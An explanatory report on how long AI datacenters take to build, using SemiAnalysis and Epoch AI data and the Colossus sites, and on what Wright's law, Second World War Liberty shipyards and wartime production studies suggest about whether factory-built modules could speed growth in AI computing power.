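# Learning curves in modular datacenter manufacturing and how fast AI computing power could grow

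## How is an AI datacenter built, and how long does it take today?

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI systems. The industry calls the computing power available for this work "compute" and measures it in H100-equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) or in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In late November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that follows datacenter construction through satellite images and permits, counted 99 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

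Crews have usually built datacenters on site, piece by piece, as they do most large buildings. Increasingly, factories make the same units repeatedly and ship them to the site, including finished wall panels and pre-wired electrical rooms. In some other industries, this kind of repetition cut costs steeply and sometimes shortened build times. If the same happened with datacenters, computing power could grow faster than current plans imply, which would affect the pace of AI progress and how early an outsider could notice a build-up. The potential gain depends on how long each step of construction takes today.

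### Site, shell and systems

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, splits a datacenter into site, shell and systems. The site is the land, grading and foundations, which can't be made in a factory. The shell is the frame, walls and roof. The systems are the electrical and mechanical equipment that powers and cools the chips.

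The systems are the hard part because AI chips use so much power in so little space. A standard Nvidia cabinet, or rack, holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and covers about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Electricity enters through a substation. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of heavy breakers) routes the current and isolates faults. If the supply fails, batteries provide power until the backup generators start. Overhead metal bars carry the power to the racks. Liquid running through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to a water loop, which leads outdoors to rows of chillers or cooling towers. This outdoor equipment is large and visible from above, so analysts can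 estimate a site's power from satellite images.

### The conventional clock

SemiAnalysis estimated how long it takes to build a reference 50-megawatt (MW) liquid-cooled hall in the United States with a stick build, meaning conventional construction with most of the work on site.

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | The developer obtains approval to build | 12–13 |
| Groundworks | Crews grade the land and pour foundations | 4–6 |
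| Structure and shell | Crews raise the frame, walls and roof | 2.5–4.5 |
| Fit-out | Trades install the electrical and mechanical systems | 7–11 |
| Commissioning | Engineers test the systems, singly and then together | 3–8 |

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that construction takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking to a hall ready for servers. Permitting must finish before construction starts, so the whole project takes 30 to 35 months or more.

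Fit-out is the longest stage on site because it needs so much skilled labour in one place. It takes about 12,000 hours of field work per megawatt, or 600,000 hours for the hall, with about 300 tradespeople in the building at the peak. Electricians account for 30 to 40% of the labour on a datacenter project. Switchgear and transformers have to be ordered early because they can take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

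Commissioning is harder to shorten. Engineers start up each unit, then run each system, and finally run everything together while they stage failures, such as the loss of a power feed or a pump. The utility connection, generators and batteries are only connected to each other on site, so the last tests have to happen there. At large sites, the slowest step is often checking that every power unit, panel and sensor is wired correctly and has the right address in the building's control system.

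These figures come from a model of a typical hall, not from records of finished projects. Elsewhere in the same article, Bontigui and colleagues put a stick-built hall at about 16.7 months, which is below their own range. Their fit-out figure also assumes some preassembled electrical equipment, which most builders already use. They estimate that moving as much of the build as possible into factories would cut the construction window by about a third. They are wary of claims of faster builds because some builders count only from the start of fit-out, and some schedules of six to nine months depend partly on shortened commissioning, which leaves faults to appear once the servers are running.

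### The latest of three dates

A datacenter can start computing only once its building is ready, its power is available and its chips have been delivered. If the building will be ready in month 20, the chips in month 22 and the power in month 26, the site starts in month 26. Using factory-made parts to finish the building in month 12 would not change that date. Engineers call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path, and in this example construction is not on it.

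Poor timing costs the most when chips arrive before the datacenter can run them. Bontigui and colleagues put the chips for one megawatt at about $30 million and write that cost off over five years, or $500,000 a month. At that rate, chips for a 50 MW hall lose about $25 million in value for each month they sit in a warehouse. Operators therefore have a strong reason to align chip deliveries with the completion of the building and its power connection, and little reason to pay for a fast building that will wait for power.

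### Lead time, throughput and doubling time

Lead time is how long one project takes from the decision to build until the capacity works. Throughput is how much capacity a builder completes per month or year. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them changes the conclusions.

If a company starts one 50 MW hall every month, each with a lead time of 24 months, then once the first halls are done it finishes 600 MW a year and always has 24 halls under construction. If it halves the lead time to 12 months but still starts one hall a month, halls on the old and new schedules finish side by side for a year, and the company completes 12 more halls, or 600 MW, than it otherwise would have by then. After that, it goes back to finishing 600 MW a year. Total capacity grows in a straight line, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

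Shorter builds raise throughput only if the company starts more halls. If crews are the limit, halving the time each crew spends on a hall lets it build twice as many, and throughput doubles. If land, power, chips or money is the limit, the crews finish sooner but the company can't start more halls, so throughput stays the same.

Doubling time is how long it takes for capacity, or the amount added each quarter, to double. It can be much shorter than the lead time if builders commit far enough ahead. For example, if completions double every nine months and each project takes 24 months, builders must start more than six times as many halls as they are finishing. With a 12-month lead time, they need to start only two and a half times as many. A shorter lead time therefore makes fast growth less risky, even where it doesn't directly increase throughput, because builders don't have to predict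 demand two years ahead.

### What the satellite record shows

Dates from real sites provide a check on the modelled timeline. Epoch AI counts construction as starting when land clearing or building work becomes visible in satellite images or local permits, which leaves out most of the permitting year. It counts a site as operational at the first indication of live electrical load. If the only evidence is a finished building, Epoch assumes the site becomes operational 150 days after the roof goes on, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. A site reaches a gigawatt when its total facility power does. Facility power includes cooling and other overheads and is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, so this threshold is easier to reach than a gigawatt of servers.

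The 150-day assumption is somewhat questionable, because SemiAnalysis's timeline leaves 10 to 19 months for fit-out and commissioning after the shell, compared with Epoch's five. Part of the difference is probably that crews fit out one end of a building while others enclose the far end, and part is that Epoch looks for the first sign of operation on a campus. Because the assumption covers the stage that factory-made parts are meant to shorten, dates based on it cannot show whether fit-out is getting faster.

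Epoch AI expects its operational dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the true date 80% of the time, and those for other sites to be within six months. A three-month error is a quarter of a one-year build. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch's database covers around 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of its sites are American.

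Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The range was partly a forecast, because Epoch did not expect the first sites to reach a gigawatt until 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to first operation in under two years, roughly the time expected for a single 50 MW hall under conventional construction. These campuses are many times that size, so they are already being built much faster than if their halls were built one after another.

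### Colossus and Colossus 2

The most commonly quoted build time is 122 days, which is how long xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, reportedly took in 2024 to build Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, after hearing that the job would take two years. That figure isn't comparable to the build times in the table above, because xAI put the machines into a shuttered Electrolux factory, as CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* notes, so the foundations, walls and roof were already there. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first cluster had power in September, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. CRE Daily attaches the 122 days to a 300 MW facility, which overstates how much xAI built in that time. Epoch AI puts Colossus at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 280,000 in July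 2025.

Starting with an old factory building explains about half of xAI's time savings. At the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges, a datacenter takes 22 months to build, including 8.5 for groundworks and shell. xAI completed the remaining work, fit-out and commissioning, in four months instead of 13.5, and at a much larger scale. Any builder with enough crews, money and tolerance for risk might try to copy that part of the speedup.

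Colossus 2, in the same city, is a better test. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025. A first cluster with 239 MW of IT power was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. The site had 490 MW of IT power in April 2026 and 946 MW on 15 June. With Epoch's usual allowance for overheads at such sites, 946 MW of IT power means about 1.3 GW of facility power, so Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt by Epoch's definition within about 15.5 months of the first land clearing. A gigawatt of IT power took longer, between 15.5 and 21 months; Epoch's figure for late November is 1,246 MW.

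xAI had projected 12 months. Musk announced a working gigawatt cluster on 17 January 2026, when satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW, as the website 3DTested reported. Companies' own dates are a poor guide even when the company is the fastest builder around.

xAI may have had a head start on the shell again, since clearing began next to an existing building. It also didn't wait for the grid. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the expansion. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk announced a high-voltage connection to the regional grid on 29 November 2026, 21 months after clearing began. If the first cluster had depended on that connection, the wait for power would have cancelled out all the time saved on construction.

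Newer buildings at the site are going up even faster. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) put construction time at about five months for one building and expect about four for another. An experienced crew is adding these buildings next to a working campus, and the figures cover only construction, not the time until the chips start running.

### How fast capacity is growing, and what it costs

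Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, found that new global AI capacity, measured as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, doubles about every nine months. These quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

Individual sites have grown faster. Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Epoch fitted this trend to ten record-setting observations, and its estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year when it reran the fit with plausible errors in the data. The record for power at one site doubles more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Together, the two rates imply that compute per watt at the record sites rises by about 40% a year.

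In June 2026, Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when campuses already under construction in Iowa and Louisiana would bring the size of the largest site back to trend. That forecast may not hold, because Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX now aims to add about 13 GW in 2027. By early November, they had found 3.6 GW of that under construction. The rest was still only planned, though they think the target is possible.

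Epoch puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking and $12 billion pays for land, buildings, utilities and equipment such as chillers and switchgear. The total is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. SemiAnalysis gives a somewhat higher figure for construction, about $14.6 billion per gigawatt for a stick build. On Epoch's numbers, cutting construction costs by a third would lower the total cost of a gigawatt by only about a tenth, because the servers and networking would cost the same, so the case for building datacenters in factories has to rest mainly on saving time.

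## What is Wright's law, and what does it say about speed?

Wright's law is the finding that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. It is the usual reason to expect savings from repeated factory production. But factory-built datacenters would mainly save time, so the evidence behind the law is useful here only if schedules shrink along with costs, which often doesn't happen.

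### The formula

Economists write the law as

C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of unit number n, and b is a constant that differs between products. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large n already is. The saving per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Engineers call this an "80% curve". In the aircraft example that Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives, the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

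If the first unit costs $100, five doublings at 20% look like this:

| Doublings | Units made so far | New units needed for this doubling | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | $100.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $80.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $64.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | $51.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | $40.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | $32.77 |

The 32nd unit costs about a third as much as the first. Each doubling of total output takes as many new units as the builder has already made, so the savings come quickly and then slow down. A factory that makes 16 units a year completes the fifth doubling in one year, the sixth in two and the seventh in four. Costs keep falling at a steady annual rate only if output keeps growing.

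Learning rates vary a lot. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier survey in which the vast majority fell between 5% and 40%. After five doublings of cumulative production, a product at the bottom of that range costs 77% of its original price, and one at the top costs 8%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no long-run fall in price. That is hard to reconcile with *The Experience Curve*, in which the Boston Consulting Group called the effect so universal that its absence is almost a warning of mismanagement.

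### What Wright measured

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1922 he began studying how cost varied with quantity, and he published his results in 1936, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). His samples were small, with fewer than 150 planes in one series and fewer than 40 in the other, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*.

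Wright plotted the average labour cost of all the planes built so far. J. R. Crawford, who worked on Second World War aircraft, plotted the hours for each successive plane, and the formula above follows his method. The difference matters when someone borrows a learning rate from another industry. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the cost guide of GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives an example in which the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the first 20 cost $90 each, so the second ten averaged $80 each. On Wright's version of the 20% curve, $32.77 is the average cost of the first 32 units, and the thirty-second unit costs about $22.

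Wright found that labour costs fell much faster than materials costs, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019). An experienced crew wastes less time, but a plane still needs about as much aluminium. If labour and materials each follow Wright's law at different rates, their total doesn't follow it, because the part that falls more slowly makes up a growing share of the cost. Suppose a unit takes $50 of labour, falling 20% per doubling, and $50 of materials, falling 5%. The first doubling cuts the total by 12.5% and the fifth by 10%, and the rate keeps falling towards 5%. Colasuonno reports that Wright's own curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 planes.

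Labour hours can fall much more than price, as they did for Boeing's B-17 bomber. Mishina found that direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours for planes delivered in September 1941 to 15,316 hours in August 1944, an 89% drop. The price the government paid Boeing fell 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. The fall in price somewhat understates the gain because Boeing was also improving the plane, but materials made up most of the cost.

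The learning rate also depends on the type of work. A 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch, which Colasuonno summarises, put it at about 25% for assembly and 13% for machining. Boeing concluded that thorough planning and tooling before production starts cuts the hours on the first unit and leaves less to improve later. A high learning rate can therefore be a sign of poor preparation. Moving work from a building site to a well-equipped factory could likewise lower the starting cost and slow the later fall in cost.

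### Why a power law?

Wright attributed the savings to more practised workers, fewer disruptive changes, setup time spread over more planes, and better tooling that allowed less skilled labour. Mishina notes that this closely matches Adam Smith's explanation of why a pin factory with divided labour outproduces pin makers working alone. Much of Wright's explanation is about scale, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, observes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright's list doesn't explain why costs should fall by the same percentage with every doubling of cumulative output.

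*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives that pattern from a model of trial and error. In the model, a product consists of many parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of the parts that depend on it, so every redesign affects a group of d parts. At each step the model picks a part at random and draws new random costs for its group. It keeps the redesign only if the group's total cost falls.

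The simplest case is a product with one part, whose cost can be anything between 0 and 1. A random new design is cheaper than the current one half the time when the current cost is 0.5, and one time in ten when it is 0.1. A successful redesign halves the cost on average, however low the cost is. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last, so cost falls by 50% with each doubling of attempts.

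When parts depend on each other, a redesign needs several good draws at once, so it succeeds less often. The exponent b becomes 1/(γd), where d is the number of parts each redesign affects and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. With γ equal to 1, the learning rate is 29% when d is 2, 21% when d is 3 and 16% when d is 4. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, but a product with more parts takes longer to reach it.

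In most real designs, some parts affect many more parts than others do. The part that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost, and the whole product improves only as fast as that part does, in rare large steps.

If this is roughly how improvement works, products made of self-contained units with few connections between them should get cheaper faster, which favours modular construction. But in the model, improvement depends on attempts at redesign, so it follows Wright's law only if those attempts rise in step with output. A factory that makes an unchanged design for years isn't attempting any redesigns. Standardisation helps workers get faster at a fixed task but removes some chances to find a better one.

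### Why a good fit doesn't prove that production cut the cost

In 1979, Sahal pointed out that Wright's law can appear without any learning. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially, x = A·e^(gt), and unit cost falls exponentially for some unrelated reason, y = B·e^(−mt). Solving the output equation for t and substituting it into the cost equation gives

y = constant × x^(−m/g)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with b = m/g. For example, if cumulative output doubles every year and cost falls 20% a year only because a raw material is getting cheaper, an analyst will find a learning rate of exactly 20%, even though the factory has not become more efficient.

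Real data closely fit this pattern. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues estimated b directly for 62 technologies and also calculated it as m/g, and the two values nearly matched. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues got the same result for 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Some of their learning rates make no sense if taken literally. In 78 years of data on milk, cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year, while the performance measure they used in place of cost improved by about 2% a year. The resulting exponent implies that each doubling of cumulative milk output cuts the cost by 83%. Dairy farming presumably improved for reasons other than cumulative output, and dividing by a tiny growth rate produced a huge exponent.

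Causation can also run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. Annual output usually rises along with cumulative output, so statistics alone can rarely separate the effect of practice from the effect of bigger factories. Lafond and colleagues conclude that researchers have established a correlation between cost and cumulative output but not a causal link.

Both explanations predict the same costs while output grows at its usual rate, but their predictions differ in a surge. Suppose cumulative output normally doubles every year and costs fall 20% a year. A builder who quadruples cumulative output in one year should expect costs to fall 36% if production drives the decline, but only 20% if costs just fall with time. The Second World War is a useful test because military orders drove output up regardless of price, which is why Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied it.

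The simple law also doesn't allow costs to go back up, because cumulative output can only rise. But at Boeing, hours per B-17 rose from 15,316 in August 1944 to 21,357 in December as the company cut production. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that data on unit costs contradict the simple law and fit a version in which experience fades over time. It also found that only some experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A builder that stops for a year, or changes its design with each new generation of chips, probably can't count every unit it has ever made toward its experience.

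### How well the law forecasts

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the early part of a record and checking its predictions against the rest. They compared it with other formulas, including a general form of Moore's law (cost falls exponentially with time) and a rule based only on annual output. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. The annual-output rule did worse over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative experience lowers costs beyond the effect of scale. The gap was small, so scale probably explains a good part of the savings.

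Forecast errors grow over time. In the error model that Nagy and colleagues fitted, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and nearly 3 after twenty. Forecasts for a single producer can be poor even in the short run. Colasuonno reports that when the economist Armen Alchian applied average curves to wartime aircraft, his predictions for the first 1,000 planes were off by about 25%, and curves fitted to each manufacturer's own record did little better.

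Lafond and colleagues worked out why errors grow. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a year's random shock to cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes that went into the fit. Random shocks accumulate, which gives the τ. A slightly wrong learning rate does more damage the further ahead one looks, which gives the τ²/m. With shocks of 10% a year and five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.4 after five and 1.7 after ten.

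This version assumes that cumulative output keeps growing at its past rate. If it instead grows twice as fast, the τ²/m term quadruples, and the typical error after five years rises from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.65. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when production accelerates sharply, as it would in a rush to build compute.

These tests also make the law look somewhat better than it is. Lafond and colleagues used producers' actual later output in the formula, but a real forecaster would have to predict that too. Their data came from learning curves that other researchers had chosen to publish, and they kept only products that had clearly improved. They think the traditional 20% figure almost surely reflects the same kind of selection.

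### Cost per unit and time per unit

Wright's law predicts cost or labour hours per unit, and neither determines how many weeks a project takes. For example, if ten electricians work for 10 weeks while ten pipefitters work for 20 weeks, and four engineers then test everything for 10 weeks, the project takes 30 weeks and 340 person-weeks of labour.

Suppose practice halves the time the electricians need. Labour falls to 290 person-weeks, but the project still takes 30 weeks because the engineers have to wait for the pipes. If the pipefitters halve their time too, labour falls to 190 person-weeks and the project takes 20 weeks. But the contractor may prefer to send five pipefitters for the original 20 weeks, since that costs the same and frees the other five for another job. The project then takes 30 weeks again, even though it needs 44% less labour than it did at the start.

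Saving money on any task lowers the total cost, but saving time on a task brings the finishing date forward only if that task is on the critical path. Part of that path may be time spent waiting for a permit, for concrete to cure or for a transformer to arrive, which a more practised crew can't shorten.

Even when practice shortens tasks on the critical path, the formula applies only to those tasks. If both trades in the example cut their time by 20% per doubling, then after five doublings the pipefitting takes 6.6 weeks. Testing still takes 10, so the project takes 16.6 weeks. Applying the 20% to the whole schedule would predict 9.8 weeks.

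A builder can also shorten a schedule without any learning by adding crews, running night shifts and overlapping tasks, often at a higher cost per unit. xAI fitted out and started its first Colossus site in about four months without having built anything like it before.

Higher output doesn't prove shorter build times either. Boeing's main plant built 5 B-17s in September 1941 and 362 in March 1944, a 72-fold increase. Labour productivity explains at most about a ninefold increase, because labour hours per plane never fell below 15,316. The rest, roughly eightfold or more, must have come from additional labour. If the plant had 72 times as many planes in progress at once, each plane could have taken as long to build as before. Mishina's figures on labour hours and monthly output aren't enough to determine how long each plane took.

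There is much less direct evidence on duration than on cost. Psychologists have fitted the same equation to individuals practising a task, but labour hours equal elapsed time only when one person works alone, not when several crews work in parallel. The large datasets behind the forecasting tests mostly record costs and prices. The increasing pace of new buildings at the Colossus 2 datacenter suggests that construction speeds up with experience, but this evidence consists of one estimate and one forecast at a single campus. American shipyards in the Second World War provide better evidence because they built the same ship hundreds of times and recorded both the days and the labour hours each one took.

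## What did American shipyards learn in the Second World War?

In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency responsible for merchant shipping, began a crash programme to build cargo ships, mainly a standard freighter called the Liberty ship. According to Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999), 16 yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships over four years, an average of about 13 a week and by far the longest production run of any class of ship. The National Park Service's *Ships from the Home Front* gives slightly higher counts of 2,710 ships and 18 yards.

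The time to build a Liberty ship fell from more than six months to about 30 days. For decades economists cited this as a textbook case of learning by doing, but later studies with better data found that practice explains a smaller share of the gain.

### One design, built in sections

The Maritime Commission adapted a British design for mass production. Shipbuilders had traditionally put a hull together piece by piece on the slipway, the sloping berth from which it slides into the water. The Liberty yards did much of this work in a prefabrication area, where welders joined steel plates into major sections of the ship. Rails or movable cranes carried the sections to a slipway, and large cranes lifted them onto the hull. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet (about 180 kilometres) of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour.

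The yard usually laid the next keel on the empty slipway within 24 hours of a launch. Crews at a nearby dock then finished the launched ship, doing the electrical work, joinery and final painting and adding the rigging and lifeboats. The yard handed the ship over on the day they finished. In datacenter terms, the yards built much of the shell in a workshop but still did the final fit-out on the finished structure.

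Henry Kaiser's yards became the most famous, but he had no shipyards, no shipbuilders and no experience of building ships when Britain asked his group of construction companies for freighters in 1940. A University of Houston history describes how he divided the job so that each new worker had to learn only a small piece of it. Workers had less to learn because of how he organised the work, not because they had practised it.

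### Days fell faster than hours

Thompson reports that labour productivity on Liberty ships rose about 40% a year for three years, a rate that halves the labour hours per ship in two years. The time from keel laying to delivery fell more, and by late 1943 it was a sixth or less of what it had been for the first ships. The yards must therefore have been putting about three times as many labour hours into each ship per day.

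Prefabrication made that possible. Only so many welders fit inside one hull, but hundreds more can work on sections of the same ship in a workshop. Prefabrication also makes the fall in build times look somewhat larger than it was, because build time was counted from keel laying and a yard could begin making a ship's sections before then. Some datacenter builders similarly quote times that begin at fit-out.

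The slipway was usually the bottleneck. According to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*, the average time a ship spent there fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. If each round was the same size, the time fell by about 38% with each doubling of output, which is an unusually steep learning curve. That figure also includes the effect of moving work off the slipway. Oregon Shipbuilding, the fastest yard, kept up a pace of 17 days per round in mid-1943.

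Because slipways were scarce, shortening the time each ship spent on one directly raised output. A yard with ten slipways that needs each one for 85 days per ship launches about 43 ships a year. At 17 days, it launches about 215 without building more slipways. Datacenters have no exact equivalent, since a finished hall stays on its land. The closest equivalent is a crew that moves on to the next hall.

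Practice did little to shorten the time it took to open a shipyard. A new yard needed about a year to get going, so a decision to add yards produced few extra ships during that time. A company that has to build a factory before it can make datacenter modules faces a similar delay.

The most famous build time is a poor guide for planning. In Richmond, California, a Kaiser yard launched the Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes after laying her keel, and finished her three days later. Naval Gazing calls this a propaganda exercise that relied on extensive prefabrication and massive use of resources. The yards couldn't build every ship that way because steel and engines were short. A Liberty hull took 3,425 tons of steel, according to *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, a page by the keepers of the surviving ship SS John W. Brown. A slipway that launches a ship every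 17 days therefore uses about 200 tons a day, but at the *Peary*'s pace it would use about 740. Once assembly is that quick, the supply of steel and engines sets the schedule, as power and chips may do for datacenters.

According to Vernon's *The State of US Shipbuilding*, British yards using traditional methods could build similar ships for less than Kaiser's Richmond yard, but couldn't build nearly as many. The Maritime Commission accepted the extra cost because it needed volume.

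### How much of the gain was learning?

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to measure learning in the wartime shipyards. He thought they were a good place to look for it because they had new products and mass-production methods, workers who had never built ships, and successful managers who hadn't either. For the same reasons, the yards tend to overstate how much to expect from learning in industries with more experience, since a contractor whose electricians have already wired twenty datacenters has less left to learn.

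He started from an equation of this form:

Q = Z^b × e^(at) × K^k × L^m

Q is a yard's output, Z is its total output so far, t is time, K is its capital (slipways, cranes, workshops) and L is its labour hours. The constants a, b, k and m measure how strongly each variable affects output. The t term captures improvement that comes with time, regardless of what the yard builds. Doubling Z multiplies output by 2^b with the same workers and equipment, which is Wright's law stated in terms of output. Rapping attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning by the workers and by the yards as organisations.

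Rapping's equation assumes that a yard never loses experience. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) instead gave output less weight as it aged. They concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output significantly overstates how much of it lasts. They also found that yards gained only mildly from one another's experience. If datacenters are similar, an industry with ten builders would learn more slowly than its total output suggests.

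Thompson objected to the earlier studies' figures for capital, K, because they relied on poor data about the yards' equipment. He used the US National Archives to reconstruct what each yard had invested, then put the new figures into the equation. The estimated rate of learning proved sensitive to them. He found that earlier studies had largely overestimated learning, and that labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more capital (Thompson, 2001).

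Suppose a yard adds cranes every few months and each worker's output rises as a result. If the data show the equipment as unchanged, experience is the only variable in the equation that rises with output per worker, so the cranes' contribution is counted in b. With accurate capital figures, it is counted in k.

They don't settle the matter, though, and Thompson warns that the effects of experience and equipment are hard to separate. A yard delivering its hundredth ship had more practice than at its tenth, and usually more equipment too. The estimate depends on the few yards and months in which one grew much faster than the other. It is also unclear what counts as learning. If managers learned from building ships which cranes they needed, the cranes were partly a product of experience.

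Thompson also collected data on ship quality and found that part of the measured productivity growth had come at its expense. A hasty weld takes fewer hours, so a yard that rushes its welds looks more efficient if only hours are counted. Datacenter builders who cut commissioning short can also look more efficient than they are.

A. D. Searle, who published the first figures on the yards in 1945, found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Later researchers took this as evidence that management matters. The variation is also a reason not to expect the rest of the industry to match the fastest builder's record with practice.

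### Did war production in general get cheaper with experience?

Ships are one product, and 16 yards are a small sample. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) looked at American war production as a whole. Military orders depended little on price. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated procurement, listed speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts, and price was no longer on the list. Output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so it no longer rose steadily with time.

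One of their examples is the Ford M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout. If high monthly output had caused the savings, hours per car should have risen again when output fell.

Researchers assembled three sets of records and estimated how much cost fell with each doubling of cumulative output, first ignoring time and then allowing for steady improvement over time.

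| Measure | Records | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of total decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit (mostly aircraft, some vehicles and ships) | 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of munitions | 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier version did, that experience and time contributed about equally overall to the fall in costs. Monthly output had almost no effect once experience and time were accounted for.

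This helps answer the question left open in the last section about what happens to costs when output surges. In that section's example, costs fall 36% if production drives the whole decline and 20% if time does. If each drives half, costs fall about 28%. A rush to build still lowers costs further, but by less than a learning curve fitted to ordinary years would predict.

The estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. Labour hours fell about eight times as fast as unit costs, partly because aircraft dominate the labour-hours data and perhaps partly because factories were adding machinery, a problem Thompson also found in the shipyards. In the contract-price data, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, though the margins of error were wide. They had no monthly data on research spending for individual products. Most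 of these factories mass-produced fixed designs, whereas datacenter builders have to accommodate new chips every year or two.

The results also varied by product, with costs falling sharply as experience grew in some cases and hardly moving in others. Lafond and colleagues advise relying on a surge only where the product already has a good record.

### Learning under pressure

Manufacturers may not become more productive through practice alone. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) found that most of the productivity gains at American aircraft plants came in plants that were already short of capacity.

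The military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a plant that was improving anyway accumulated more output, and in the older studies that output looked like the cause of the improvement. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this in the aircraft data. To get around it, he measured demand using the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers. Demand for bombers depended mainly on strategy, so a rise in bomber production at other plants reflects a rise in demand that has little to do with how well one particular plant is run.

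In the 2023 working paper, Ilzetzki estimated that productivity in the average plant rose by a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand, after adjusting for how intensively the plant used its machinery. He then compared plants by how stretched they were at the start of the war, based on shift patterns, weekly hours per worker and local labour shortages. After the same increase in demand, productivity in the stretched plants grew 60 to 100% faster over the following year than in the less stretched ones.

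The stretched plants were more likely to replace custom, nearly handmade production with production lines and interchangeable parts, although Ilzetzki calls the evidence for this suggestive. In the six months after a jump in demand, they moved about 10% of their production hours to outside feeder plants, while plants with spare capacity outsourced no more than before. They also did better at keeping workers from staying home or quitting.

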